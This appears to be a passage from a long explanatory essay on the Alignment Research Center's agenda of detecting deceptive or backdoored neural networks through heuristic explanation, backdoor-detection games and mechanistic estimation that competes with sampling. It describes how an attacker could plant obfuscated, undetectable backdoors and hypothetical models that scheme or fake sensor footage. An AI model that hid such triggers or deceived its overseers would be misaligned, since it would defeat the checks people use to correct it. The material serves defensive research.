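This statement seems to contain a mistake. Each input has a 2⁻ⁿ chance of giving an all-negative output, so on average one of the 2ⁿ inputs does. If the outputs are nearly independent, about 37 per cent of random networks have no such input. No verifier could accept all of these networks and still reject 99 per cent of random networks. The property would be as rare as it should be if it concerned only half of the outputs.

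Even with that repair, the networks are a less clean test than the circuits. The outputs of random reversible circuits depend on each other only to an exponentially small degree, while for networks the dependence shrinks more slowly, unless perhaps the network is exponentially wide. The result also relies on an approximation that ignores some effects of finite width. Dunbar and Aaronson take no position on whether their conjecture is true. They think that if ARC's original conjecture is false, that would be evidence that inscrutable circuits can be common, and that we should expect them inside AI models. That is a lot to infer from its being false, since an occasional inexplicable circuit at ever larger sizes would be enough to make it false.

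### A game of backdoors

Even if explanations exist, they may be hard to find. Before he left ARC in 2024, Christiano worked with three colleagues on a problem that illustrates this difficulty. Their paper, *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024), uses a backdoored network as a model of a deceptively aligned one, since both behave well except on rare inputs, and formulates backdoor detection as a game.

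The game uses a class F of functions that map n bits to 0 or 1, such as all circuits up to a certain size.

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution of inputs and a function f from F.
2. A random draw from that distribution picks the trigger, x*.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from F. It must differ from f at x*, but on at most a fraction ε of all inputs.
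4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives f with a random input x, or f* with the trigger x*. The defender sees the function's full description and has to say which pair it is.

The class is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some method wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker. The defender gets a particular input to judge because cryptographers showed in 2022 how to plant backdoors that nobody can detect from the network alone.

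The trigger must be random and hidden from the attacker until f is chosen. Suppose F contains the functions that output 1 on exactly one input. An attacker who knew the trigger x* in advance could choose an f that outputs 1 only at x*, and an f* that outputs 1 only at some other random input. In either case the defender would see a function that outputs 1 at one random point, along with an unrelated random input, and could only guess which function it had been given.

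With unlimited computing time, the defender's chances depend on how flexible the class is. The usual measure is the VC dimension d, the largest number of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of answers. Christiano and colleagues prove that the best achievable confidence is

max(½, 1 − Θ(dε))

where Θ hides a constant factor. The defender wins reliably when ε is much smaller than 1/d.

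To win, the defender takes labelled examples from the suspect function and uses them to predict the answer on the suspect input. The examples are few enough that they probably miss every input where the attacker changed the function. The defender repeats this for many rounds with fresh examples and raises the alarm if most predictions disagree with the function's actual output. If d is 100 and ε is one in a million, each round can use about 200,000 examples, and the defender loses less than 0.2 per cent of games.

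The prediction method behind this theorem takes exponential time. If the defender must work in polynomial time, a similar strategy still succeeds for any class that an algorithm can learn efficiently from random examples. The paper also gives examples of classes that a defender can protect efficiently but no algorithm can learn efficiently, though these examples are contrived. Decision trees are a natural class that is faster to defend than to learn, at least when all inputs are equally likely.

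### Looking at the mechanism

The defence for decision trees uses no learning. A decision tree checks one bit of the input at a time until it reaches a leaf, which gives the answer. Only about one random input in a million reaches a given leaf after 20 checks. An attacker who may change the answer on very few inputs has to use a trigger that ends at a deep leaf, either in the original tree or in the altered one, and random inputs rarely reach deep leaves in a tree of moderate size. So the defender only has to count the checks and flag the input if there are too many. This takes no longer than running the tree once.

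Christiano and colleagues call such a defence mechanistic because it examines how the function computed its output. It is a small, fully worked example of what ARC hoped to do with anomaly detection. Learning defences are less promising against deceptive alignment, because in that scenario a similar learning process produced the deceptive network. A mechanistic defence might detect the part of the network that determines whether it is in training.

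However, the obvious extension to other functions fails. Thomas Read found a formula built from AND and OR gates that has a backdoor on exactly one input, yet each gate receives every combination of its inputs at least one time in eight, so a detector looking for gates in an unusual state would find nothing. Rewriting the formula in a simpler, equivalent form turns the backdoor into a single part that switches on for only one in 2ⁿ⁻¹ inputs. Before looking for anomalies, the defender would therefore have to find the right way to write the function, which is a kind of search for an explanation.

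### A program that hides its workings

Christiano and colleagues prove that the defender loses for circuits in general, assuming that some functions are easy to compute but hard to invert and that indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) is possible. Most cryptographers accept both assumptions. An obfuscator rewrites a program to make it hard to understand without changing its behaviour. iO guarantees that if two programs of the same size always behave identically, no efficient observer can tell which of them an obfuscated version came from.

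The attacker starts with a pseudorandom function, whose outputs look like coin tosses to anyone without its secret key K. The original f is an obfuscated program that contains K. When the attacker learns the trigger x*, he "punctures" the key at that input. The punctured key gives the right answer on every other input, but the answer at x* still looks random to anyone who has only the punctured key. The backdoored f* is an obfuscated program that uses the punctured key on every input except x*, where it returns the wrong answer, which is written into the program.

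The argument that the defender can't win uses a third program, which has the punctured key and the right answer written in at x*. This program behaves exactly like f, so obfuscation makes the two indistinguishable. It differs from f* only in the written-in bit, and without K nobody can efficiently tell which value of that bit is right. So no polynomial-time defender can tell f with a random input from f* with its trigger meaningfully better than chance.

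This is a serious problem for any worst-case method that starts from finished weights. A large enough neural network can simulate any circuit, so some possible networks have backdoors that no efficient analysis can find. A very short explanation still exists in those cases, because anyone who has K can compute the right answer at x* and see that the network gives the wrong one. The theorem therefore doesn't conflict with the no-coincidence conjecture, which requires only that good advice exist.

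Christiano and colleagues think it unlikely that SGD would produce their construction in ordinary training, but much more plausible that a trained network is obfuscated in some looser sense, since researchers still struggle to reverse-engineer ordinary networks. *My research methodology* requires a failure story to be plausible, and "SGD invents an obfuscator" probably isn't. But anyone who dismisses the story has to say what SGD does instead, and "SGD never makes networks that are hard to understand" is vague and doubtful.

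### Watching the structure form

ARC's answer is to use evidence from training as well as the finished weights. In the backdoor game, a defender who had watched the attacker at work would know K and win easily. People who train a network have the data and every intermediate version of the weights, and Christiano and colleagues suggest that this may be enough to expose a trigger despite any obfuscation.

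By 2026 this had become part of the main plan. Winer, of ARC, grants that if someone could obfuscate a model's weights in this way, the usual kinds of mechanistic analysis would be hopeless in the worst case. ARC wants to follow training and record each new structure as SGD adds it. Whenever the model learns a fact, that fact would be added to the advice. If the model later forms a plan that relies on chemistry unknown to humans, the estimator will have that chemistry too and should be able to predict the plan's consequences. Winer agrees, very loosely, that this amounts to training a second model that is honest by construction.

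An earlier post from the Alignment Research Center, *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?*, argues that finding explanations might take a manageable amount of computation. If an explanation of some behaviour of GPT-3 needs no more parameters than the model's own 175 billion, a blind search for the explanation would take no longer than a blind search for the model. If training instead improves the model through many small changes, each one should require only a small change to the explanation, so a search running alongside training could keep up. The same might hold for gradient descent, though that is harder to analyse.

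This argument also somewhat weakens the threat from cryptography. The attacker in the game gets the backdoored function without searching, because he already has the key. SGD would have to search for the function, so a fair comparison is between the computation needed for that search and the computation needed to find the explanation.

Explanations can be larger than the thing they explain. The rules of the Game of Life fit into perhaps 200 bits, while the explanation for some regularity in it might be a moving pattern of 250 cells. ARC replies that such a pattern matters only if it often arises by chance in a large random grid, in which case a search that uses as much computing time as the simulation should find it too. ARC therefore conjectures that finding an explanation never takes more computation than finding and running the model. ARC had no clear counterexample, but said it also had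 no strong argument that the conjecture holds in the worst case.

The post raises the suspicion that ARC has only moved the whole difficulty of alignment into the step of finding an explanation. It answers that a precisely stated search problem is still progress over a problem that nobody can define. It also argues that failure would be informative. If a computer can't learn to tell good actions from bad ones even when people supply perfect labels, then in a sense the model doesn't "know" the difference, and no reporter could extract it.

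Watching training narrows what "worst case" means. In 2021 Christiano wanted a method that works for any network training might plausibly produce. Now the method has to work for any network that SGD builds while someone monitors training from the first step. It still assumes nothing about which concepts or goals the network acquires, which is a large part of the original standard. But it assumes that structure enters the weights gradually enough to recognise as it appears, and no one has stated that assumption precisely. ARC's own counterexample to training reporters in gradual stages was a new way of making predictions, one that a network could not reach in small steps.

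The narrower standard would also make the method unusable for an auditor who has only a finished model, such as one published for download. Matolcsi asks what would happen if a company had stopped training from scratch and was only refining an old base model. He thinks ARC's position was that this could make the plan fail, and that ARC might have to ask the company to start again.

### What deserves an explanation

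Matolcsi's greatest doubt, which is unrelated to cryptography, concerns facts about the training data that an explanation has to accept without explaining them. He calls these empirical regularities. For example, the language model GPT-2 continues "Barack" with "Obama" because one word usually follows the other in its training data. The full reason for that pattern includes the 2008 election and the history behind it, none of which is inside the network.

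It is hard to know which observed regularities an explanation can accept as brute facts. One regularity seen in tests is that the model behaves nicely whenever someone asks it to. An explanation that accepts this as a brute fact is useless, because a deceptive model could show the same regularity.

When Matolcsi left in January 2025, ARC planned to use a loss function to score how much each part of an explanation matters, rather than draw a sharp line. The search for explanations would have a fixed budget, set as a percentage of the model's training compute. It would start with the easiest and most important things and, with luck, cover everything that could hide deception before the budget ran out. Matolcsi calls the problem of using this budget well "capacity allocation". He thinks it is crucial for explaining anything interesting and that nobody knows how to do it.

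Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but has no theory connecting the two. By any ordinary standard, an explanation that derives both from gravity is better than one that lists them separately. But a search rewarded for such improvements might use all its resources on physics the model hasn't learned. If the model is nice in tests because it wants power and has worked out that being nice is the way to get it, however, the search must detect that. ARC usually answered that the explanation should contain as much knowledge as the model does. Matolcsi never understood how to make that precise.

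One idea was to use a definition of catastrophe to guide the search for explanations. A weaker, trusted AI with plenty of time to think could judge whether each action of a stronger AI is catastrophic. Researchers would treat the two AIs as one system and try to explain why it so rarely judges an action catastrophic. Tracing that judgment backwards might lead to the parts of the stronger AI that matter, but ARC had no concrete method for doing this.

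Explanations that refer to goals cause a further difficulty. You expect a shop to have food tomorrow because the staff are competent and it is their job to fill the shelves, and you don't need to know which lorry brings it. Any short account of a world full of people has to rely on their goals and abilities in this way. But "the AI wants the cameras to show a diamond, and it is very capable" explains the camera footage equally well whether the AI guards the diamond or fakes the footage.

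### The replies

Some readers thought that SGD already offered a solution. Without explicit rules for when to memorise "Obama" or derive falling fruit from something more general, it makes such trade-offs well enough, and a search for explanations that runs parallel to SGD might inherit them. However, SGD only has to lower the model's loss. The search has to uncover scheming even when doing so simplifies nothing and improves no prediction, while leaving out countless unimportant details for which the same is true.

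One ARC researcher first hoped to postpone the issue by working on networks that carry out well-defined algorithms, where everything can in principle be explained. After discussing it with others, he agreed with Matolcsi that no realistic safety application can avoid empirical regularities, because any model worth worrying about learns from real data. He still expected the issue to be easier to resolve once ARC had a working notion of explanation.

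In 2026 a researcher who had returned to ARC gave a bolder answer. ARC used to think that even a logical fact, such as a queen being worth nine pawns, might be a brute regularity. It now holds that everything in a purely computational system needs explaining. On this view, if a chess program wins much less often after losing its queen, ARC should be able to derive the size of the drop from the program's structure, and more accurately than by playing a batch of games.

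The budget problem also changes, because ARC no longer wants to pick an explanation for each question. It hopes that SGD, or something like it, will learn one explanation during training that helps with typical questions about the network. This explanation would have roughly as many parameters as the network. It would leave out details without any structure, which the estimator would handle by computing for longer. ARC has since formalized this hope as a "train and explain" statement.

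The researcher still had to choose which facts about the world to include, and proposed learning them from data, much as the AI does, with a preference for simple facts. "Obama follows Barack" takes up a tiny part of a model, but "this model always behaves nicely" is about as complicated as the model itself. A learner that prefers simple facts would therefore not accept the nice behaviour without explanation. It would have to derive it from simpler facts and the model's internal workings, where scheming should show up.

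This answer is better than the one ARC had in 2025, mainly because it can be shown to be wrong. If ARC can't explain a network that plays chess or sorts numbers, it can no longer attribute the failure to an irreducible fact about the world. The researcher admitted that the change makes the plan look much more ambitious and moves the difficulty to its earlier steps. Nobody had yet tested the treatment of real data, and the researcher wanted to leave that until ARC could explain networks in purely computational settings. Matolcsi was no longer close enough to the work to judge the update.

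He had set his own standard in 2025, when ARC was trying to explain small networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a list. Explaining one such task would impress him, but he would want to look at the details before changing his mind about the wider plan. A single method that explained several networks doing different tasks would surprise him and give him real hope.

ARC had not got that far by 2026, when Winer wrote that it had no complete list of the kinds of structure a network can contain, no settled way to encode them and no full understanding of what an estimator should do once somebody points one out. ARC did not fully understand any non-trivial problem of this type. Winer thinks that good toy examples would help a great deal, and that continued failure to find them would be "a huge red flag".

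## 2025 and 2026: estimating a network's behaviour without sampling

For three years, ARC's researchers working on heuristic explanations could compare an estimator with a list of desired properties, but they had no way to decide when an estimate was good enough. In 2025 they began to measure their methods against sampling. Engineers usually estimate a network's average behaviour by running it on random inputs and averaging the results. ARC set out to do at least as well, with the same amount of computation, by reasoning from the weights.

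In the Alignment Research Center's 2025 *Competing with sampling*, Neyman writes that work on estimators that compete with sampling brought the fastest progress he had seen since he first interned at the center in 2022. Anyone can check by experiment or proof whether an estimator beats sampling, and such estimators can be used to estimate the probability of a catastrophe.

He gives a simple example in which structure helps. Suppose a program classifies an output as catastrophic only if three conditions all hold, and each holds for one input in a million. If the network's structure shows that the conditions are independent, the probability of catastrophe is about 10⁻¹⁸. Sampling would take around 10¹⁸ runs to find one case, but three million runs are enough to estimate the three probabilities separately and multiply them.

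### The matching sampling principle

Let M be a type of network, θ its weights and M_θ(x) the number it outputs for an input x made of random bits. In the intended use, M also includes the program that recognises catastrophes, so the output is 1 for a catastrophe and 0 otherwise. The goal is to estimate the average output, E_x[M_θ(x)].

A sampler that runs the network 1/ε² times has an expected squared error of ε² times the variance of the output. With ε = 0.01, it makes 10,000 runs. If the output is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the variance is ¼ and the typical error is 0.005.

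ARC's first version of the matching sampling principle (MSP) is that every type of network M has an estimator G, and every θ has some advice π, at most a constant factor longer than θ itself, such that for every ε:

- G(θ, π, ε) runs in time O(Time(M_θ)/ε²), which is the sampler's time up to a constant factor.
- Its squared error is at most ε² Var_x[M_θ(x)].
- It is mechanistic.

The flaw is that whoever writes the advice π can put the average output in it, so G only has to copy it.

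Neyman's repair is to ask many questions about the same network. The network now takes two inputs, a context c and the usual x, and G has to estimate the average over x for a context drawn at random. As an illustration, c could be the first half of a prompt and x the second half. With 100 bits of context there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible questions, and the advice has no room for all the answers. The condition on the error becomes

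E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² E_c[Var_x[M_θ(c, x)]]

Requiring accuracy on every c would be too strict. The context might be a computer program that M runs on x, and advice written before anyone has chosen the program can't explain the worst possible one.

This version guarantees only that good advice exists, while the "train and explain" version adds a way to get it. Let T be a training algorithm that turns a random seed s into weights θ, where the seed fixes the starting weights and the order of the data. For every T, there must be an explaining algorithm E that turns the same seed into advice, with a running time at most proportional to T's. The bound now applies to the error averaged over s as well as c. If explaining a network takes as long as training it, the alignment tax is 100 per cent, which Neyman calls a small sacrifice for avoiding catastrophe.

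G has to use the advice without verifying it. Suppose T tries many random networks and keeps the one with the highest average output, which is high only by chance. E has followed the search and can report this, but it may have no short evidence for it. Neyman considered asking for advice that G can verify, but G would then need |θ| times as long, where |θ| is the length of the weights, and he doubted that this would be practical.

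### Why an estimator might keep up

A circuit with 100 input bits might output 1 on 49 per cent of its inputs, even though a crude argument gives an estimate of 50 per cent. With 2^100 possible inputs, that gap is too large to be chance. Sampling can detect it after about 10,000 runs, and Neyman describes two ways an estimator could detect it without sampling.

Several gates may share inputs, as in ARC's 2022 circuit, and the advice can include this fact. Or the circuit may depend on only ten of its bits and happen to output 1 for 49 per cent of their 1,024 settings. There is no reason for that figure, so the advice includes only the fact that ten bits matter, and the estimator has to check the settings. If it has time for only 512, it counts half of the rest as giving 1. Its error is then only a little smaller than a sampler's, which is why ARC claims in general only to match sampling.

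The principle would also roughly cover more sophisticated sampling methods, such as the importance sampling that performed best on small language models. Such a sampler is itself a program that turns random numbers into an estimate, so it can take the place of M.

For its safety plan, ARC needs an estimator that beats sampling by a wide margin on very rare catastrophes, because matching it would not be enough. Suppose a catastrophe has a probability of one in a trillion and the estimator has time for a million runs. The variance is then about 10⁻¹², and the bound permits a typical error of √(10⁻¹² × 10⁻⁶) = 10⁻⁹, a thousand times the probability. An estimator that always answered 0 would satisfy the bound. ARC hopes that an estimator good enough to match sampling everywhere will beat it by a wide margin on trained networks, because they have so much structure to exploit.

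### What "mechanistic" means

ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", a word that has largely replaced "heuristic" in its writing. Loosely, mechanistic estimation means deducing the average from the network's structure instead of inferring it from examples, as sampling does.

Suppose the only advice an estimator receives is a crude argument that the network's average output is 0. The estimator then runs the network on 100 of its 2ⁿ possible inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling would give an estimate of 1. According to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a mechanistic estimator should return 100/2ⁿ, which is about 0.0001 for 20-bit inputs. It should use the observed output for the 100 inputs it has checked and 0 for all the others, because the advice includes nothing about the network's structure that connects them. If the network does always output 1, ARC expects this to have a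 short explanation, and an estimator that receives the explanation may return 1.

Winer, writing for ARC in 2026, also applies the rule to the parts of a network. If two neurons rise and fall together on 100 samples, the estimator must not conclude from this that they usually do. The rule also covers anything else computed from the network, however complicated. The estimator may still use randomness, for example to choose which inputs to examine closely, as long as it doesn't generalise from them to the rest.

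Winer also describes the idea more loosely, as breaking a frightening object into pieces that can't work together against you. No single neuron can be deceptively aligned, but studying neurons one at a time would miss deception, which depends on how they interact. The pieces therefore have to be both simple and independent of each other. Many of ARC's algorithms do add up terms that they treat as uncorrelated. But this description doesn't settle which algorithms meet the principle's third condition, so for now that depends on the judgement of ARC's researchers.

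### Following a distribution through a network

ARC's main result so far concerns multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), the simplest type of neural network. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the outputs of the previous layer and applies an activation function to it. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, studied networks with n inputs, n outputs and n neurons in every hidden layer. They drew each weight at random from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 2/n, then estimated the average output of that particular network over random inputs. Much of deep-learning theory instead fixes the input and averages over all possible weights, so its results don't describe any particular network.

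The method, cumulant propagation, comes from ARC's 2022 paper on the presumption of independence. It describes the inputs by their cumulants, then approximates the cumulants of each layer in turn to estimate the average output, without running the network on any input. A setting K determines which cumulants it tracks. With K = 1, it tracks the means and one overall figure for the variance. With K = 2, it tracks all the means, variances and covariances. Higher settings add cumulants that measure departures from a bell curve.

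A made-up network with two inputs is small enough to follow by hand. The inputs x₁ and x₂ are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. Neuron A computes 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂, which has mean 0 and variance 0.6² + 0.8² = 1, and then applies ReLU, which replaces negative numbers by 0. If a total follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, its average after ReLU is

μΦ(μ/σ) + σφ(μ/σ)

Here φ is the height of the standard bell curve at a point, and Φ is the area under the curve to the left of that point. For neuron A, the formula gives a mean output of 0 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.399 = 0.399. The mean of the squared output is 0.5, so the variance is 0.5 − 0.399² = 0.341.

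Neuron B applies ReLU to x₁ alone, so it has the same mean and variance. The two neurons have a covariance of 0.6 before ReLU. After ReLU, their covariance is the sum of an infinite series, and with K = 2 the method keeps only the first term. That term multiplies 0.6 by the average slope of ReLU at each neuron. The slope is 1 for positive numbers and 0 for negative ones, so it averages 0.5, and the term is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.15. The exact covariance is 0.18.

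In the second layer, neuron C computes A − 0.5B. This total has a mean of 0.399 − 0.199 ≈ 0.199 and a variance of 0.341 + 0.25 × 0.341 − 0.15 = 0.276. The method treats the total as if it followed a bell curve, which it doesn't, and so estimates an average of 0.324 after ReLU. The correct average is 0.261.

That is a poor estimate, because C adds up only two numbers. In a wide network each neuron adds up hundreds of nearly unrelated numbers, so its total roughly follows a bell curve. The covariances between neurons are also much smaller, typically around 1/√n, or about 0.06 at a width of 256. Leaving out the rest of the series then changes a covariance by about 2 per cent instead of 17.

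A neuron's own variance doesn't shrink as the network gets wider. If the method kept only the first term there too, neuron A would get a variance of 0.25 instead of 0.341, and the error would remain at any width. Wu and colleagues therefore compute variances exactly and treat the corresponding higher cumulants similarly. When K is odd, they also track one extra number that summarizes the most important cumulants of the next order. When they removed both adjustments, the error stopped falling with width and the method was no longer competitive with sampling.

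Other researchers had already propagated means and covariances through networks. In 2026, Wu and colleagues extended this to cumulants of any order in wide random networks and analysed the error. ARC found the improvements only by trying to beat sampling, so it credits them to that new target.

### The two theorems

Both theorems cover networks with a fixed number of hidden layers, polynomial activation functions and independent random weights of the kind described above. They describe what happens as the width n grows. The tolerance ε may shrink with n, but no faster than some fixed power of 1/n.

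Theorem 5.1 guarantees an estimator that runs in O(n²/ε²) time and has a squared error of O(ε²) for each output, averaged over the random weights. Up to constant factors, this only matches the error and running time of sampling, which needs about 1/ε² runs, each multiplying by the n² weights of every layer.

Theorem 5.2 adds the condition that ε² is at most of order 1/n². The estimator can then run in time O(n/ε²), faster than sampling by a factor of n, because it stores the cumulants more compactly. At width 256 there are almost 17 million third-order cumulants, but the method can represent them with a number of entries proportional to n² instead of n³ and keep them in that form through every layer.

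Neither theorem guarantees anything at a particular width, since the constants could be large. The theorems also don't cover ReLU, which isn't a polynomial, though Wu and colleagues believe that with more effort they could extend the proofs to general activation functions. They conjecture, but haven't proved, that with L hidden layers the squared error, relative to the variance of the output, is at most a constant times (L/n)^K. With K = 4, doubling the depth would raise this bound sixteenfold, whereas the squared error of sampling doesn't grow with depth.

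### Tests at a width of 256

Wu and colleagues tested the method on ReLU networks with 2 to 12 hidden layers and widths from 4 to 256. They had to use sampling to get the correct answers, running each network about 17 billion times. They compared methods by squared error for a given number of arithmetic operations.

At a width of 256 with 2 hidden layers, the best versions of the method did about 1,000 times better than sampling. With 4 hidden layers they did 10 to 100 times better, and over 100 times in some cases. With 8 hidden layers they did worse than sampling once the method tracked fourth-order cumulants. In narrow, deep networks, tracking more cumulants could increase the error. Quasi-Monte Carlo, which spreads samples more evenly, improved on ordinary sampling by a factor of 1 to 10. The activation functions GELU and tanh gave similar results to ReLU.

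The count of operations makes the method look somewhat better than it is, because it leaves out redundant work that could be avoided only by a better program, which nobody has written yet. When judged by running time, the method still beat sampling on networks with 2 hidden layers, but the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* acknowledges that it often did worse. This looks like an engineering problem, since a small share of the operations ran inefficiently and took most of the time.

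There is also no simple formula for the averages of GELU and tanh over a bell curve, so Wu and colleagues evaluated each function at 100 chosen points and took a weighted sum. They admit that this is arguably not mechanistic, because it infers an average from the values at those points, and they leave the question for later.

### Rare events and training

To test rare events, Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU in a network with 4 hidden layers by a function that outputs 1 if its input is above 3 and 0 otherwise. They gave the method about as much computation as 5,695 sample runs. Sampling with that much computation has a larger error than guessing zero when the probability is below about one in 5,695. The method had a relative error of under 30 per cent at probabilities a hundred times lower, or about two in a million. It remained more accurate than the other methods until the probabilities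 were almost 10,000 times lower than one in 5,695, below which no method did much better than guessing zero.

One of the competing methods used sampling to measure the mean, variance and third cumulant just before the last step, then finished the calculation as ARC's method does. It came second, so third-order cumulants help with rare events, and propagating them through the network gives more accurate values than measuring them on samples. This result favours ARC's method more than its experiments on language models did, but the comparison left out importance sampling, which had performed best in those experiments.

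The estimates change smoothly with the weights, so gradient descent can train a network on them. Wu and colleagues trained a student network of width 8 to copy a random teacher of width 16, both with 4 hidden layers. They joined the two into one larger network that receives each input twice, and used cumulant propagation with K = 2 to estimate the average squared difference between the outputs. For comparison, they trained another student with ordinary SGD on batches of 36 random inputs, which took about the same compute per step. After 256 steps both students had learned something, but the one trained on ARC's estimates had learned slightly less efficiently.

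Wu and colleagues suggest two reasons. The first is that the method has good guarantees only for random networks, and the student stops being random as it learns. The second is that SGD's errors are random and partly cancel out over many steps, while ARC's estimate has the same error every time for the same weights.

ARC cares less about the speed of this sort of training than about its use against rare disasters that SGD never samples. The distillation test involved no rare disaster, so it doesn't show this benefit.

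### Products of random functions

Before the work on MLPs, ARC had tried to meet its target on a simpler problem. The problem was to estimate the probability that a random point in n-dimensional space lies on the positive side of each of k random directions. This is the probability that every neuron in a one-layer ReLU network is active.

The test for the first direction, h₁, is 1 if the point passes and 0 if it fails, and the tests for the other directions, up to h_k, are defined the same way. The answer is the average of the product h₁h₂…h_k. ARC's estimator multiplies in one test at a time and after each step replaces the result with the closest low-degree polynomial, because the expression would otherwise soon become too large to handle. It then computes the average of the final polynomial exactly. Cumulant propagation works in much the same way, alternating between exact reasoning and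 discarding the less useful information.

In the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products*, Hilton and colleagues apply this to other products of random functions. One problem is to count the solutions to a long list of random conditions, each satisfied if at least one of three statements is true. For most of the problems, their estimators match or beat sampling up to logarithmic factors. They are further behind on the permanents of random grids of 0s and 1s, which were also difficult for ARC's estimators in 2024. In 2025 ARC reported success with permanents of grids of +1s and −1s, but it now describes that case as trivial because the terms summed to give the permanent are all uncorrelated.

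None of these problems needs advice. The functions are random, so they have no learned structure to explain.

### A few hundred trained weights

Training gives a network structure. *Competing with sampling* describes early work on MLPs with a single, very wide hidden layer, where the first layer of weights is random and the second is trained. Cumulant propagation can fail on these networks because it discards high-order cumulants, which training may make the largest. ARC instead puts the coefficients of a polynomial that approximates the network into the advice, and believes that an explaining algorithm could learn them alongside SGD. The estimator then has to sum an infinite series built from these coefficients. In 2025 ARC could do this by brute force only if the hidden layer was enormous compared with the input, and was still looking for a faster way.

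The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* is a collection of fully trained networks with between 8 and 1,408 weights. The networks that ARC has studied for the longest time take in a list of numbers one at a time and output the position of the second largest. Matolcsi said he would be impressed if ARC explained a network trained on this task.

The smallest of these networks that ARC describes in detail has ten weights, takes a list of two numbers as input and gives the wrong answer for about one list in 13,000. Its output is a piecewise linear function with a few pieces. ARC's researchers worked out the error rate in a handful of operations by comparing a few coefficients on each piece, whereas sampling would need tens of thousands of runs. Under surprise accounting, their explanation comes to around 40 bits, which is plausibly as much selection as training applied, so they regard the network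 as fully understood.

The next network has 32 weights, takes three numbers as input and is right 98.5 per cent of the time. ARC roughly matched sampling by exploiting approximate symmetries, and thinks it more or less understands the network.

ARC's researchers have studied a network with 432 weights that reads ten numbers and is right 95.3 per cent of the time, but they have not yet turned their partial account of it into a good estimate of how often it is right. They found one neuron that keeps a running maximum and others that hold the maximum of all the numbers but one. They used this idea to build their own network with 22 neurons, which is right 99 per cent of the time. But the trained network has only 16 neurons, and most of them are too densely connected for this analysis. The researchers write that matching sampling on this network would be "a major research breakthrough".

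Describing what some of a network's neurons do would ordinarily count as respectable interpretability work. ARC considers it incomplete because it doesn't yield an estimate of the network's behaviour. The new target is useful because it sets this stricter standard, and it also shows how much work remains. ARC's methods easily beat sampling on random networks with hundreds of thousands of weights, but they can't yet match it on a trained network with 432.

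### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

Random networks also remain an unsolved problem, because the method loses its advantage over sampling as they get deeper. In the Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, Hilton and colleagues invited outsiders to improve on it. Contestants receive the weights of random ReLU networks and must estimate the average outputs within a limit on arithmetic operations. The warm-up round used networks with a width of 256 and 8 hidden layers, the depth at which ARC's own method had begun to perform worse than sampling.

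The contest has two prize rounds, worth $50,000 and $100,000, according to jamesrahenry's *predicting a network without running*. The prizes are for low error and for interesting ideas. Entrants may use any method, including sampling, and ARC encourages them to use language models. It wants to learn whether AI systems can make progress on its core problems now that those problems come with a score. It also warns that its operation counter is easy to cheat, and tells contestants to make sure their programs don't. For the first prize round, AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* says the organisers will rescore every entry if feedback leads them to make major changes to how they count operations.

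ARC strongly expects the best algorithms to avoid sampling altogether. If sampling won, that wouldn't refute the matching sampling principle, since someone might still find a better mechanistic method, but it would suggest that depth is a harder obstacle than ARC thinks.

### From training to an estimate

ARC wants these estimators for its plan to record structure as SGD adds it to a model, turn the record into advice for the estimator, and train the model to lower the estimated probability of catastrophe. The estimator also needs a description of the inputs the model will receive.

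ARC compares the plan to a proof by induction. Random networks are the base case, because every network starts out random. The inductive step would be a procedure that updates the advice after each step of training. Wu and colleagues call both trained networks and networks with weights chosen by an adversary a key challenge. Even for random weights, they don't know whether an estimator can match sampling as the depth grows without limit, or as the permitted error shrinks to zero at a fixed width.

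Another gap is that the theorems assume inputs follow a bell curve, but nobody has a formula for what people type into a chatbot. Finding out how often they want help with homework, for example, means generalising from samples. Winer thinks this is acceptable, because training has shaped a model to look good to people and perhaps to fool them, while nothing has shaped the world in that way. In the simplest case, you know that the inputs follow a bell curve but not its mean, so you estimate the mean from samples and then calculate the network's average output mechanistically. Winer writes that ARC has spent very little time on such problems. His distinction is sensible for homework questions but weaker for prompts from attackers, who choose their words to cause trouble.

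The plan also needs a definition of catastrophe that a computer can apply. If a weaker AI does the judging, ARC would rely on anomaly detection to identify when a smarter model fools that AI. Winer thinks the most neglected part of the agenda is the question of what to align a model to.

### Can averages cover the worst case?

ARC began with methods that had to work for any network that training might plausibly produce. Its theorems now concern the average over networks with random weights. If the average squared error is ε², at most one random network in 10,000 can have a squared error above 10,000ε². But drawing weights at random would practically never produce a trained network, so every trained network could be among the exceptions.

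ARC replies that a network that looks unusual among random networks may be typical of some more structured collection. The advice would describe that collection, and an average-case method could treat the network as a random member of it. In one version of this idea, the advice would be a shorter description of the weights, from which a computer can quickly rebuild them. ARC hopes that if an estimator goes wrong on some network, the structure responsible would also make such a description possible. An estimator would then have to handle only networks that cannot be compressed further, and ARC hopes that methods designed for random networks would work on all of those.

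Rare failures have short descriptions almost automatically. If an estimator fails on only one network in 2¹⁰⁰, you can identify any failure by its place in a list of failures, which takes about 100 bits fewer than writing out the weights. But finding the network from its place in the list could mean searching through an astronomical number of networks. ARC therefore needs every failure to have a description that is both short and fast to use, and the average-case theorems don't provide that.

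Winer's example of the difficulty is AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for playing board games. The rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed determine its weights, so the weights have a very short description, but using it means training the network again. He suggests that the advice might have to be a series of descriptions, each longer but faster to use than the last. In its post on random MLPs, the Alignment Research Center adds that compressing the weights doesn't quite work as first proposed, because a network might begin by scrambling its own weights with a function that is hard to reverse, and the structure that matters could be in the scrambled result.

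The "train and explain" version gives a better reason to think that averages might be enough. It averages over the random seed but has to hold for every training algorithm T, including one designed to produce treacherous networks, so it is still worst-case over algorithms. E also follows every step that T takes, which may help even if the finished weights are obfuscated. This is a reasonable goal for a worst-case method, but so far ARC has matched sampling mostly in settings where T draws random weights and E has nothing to explain.

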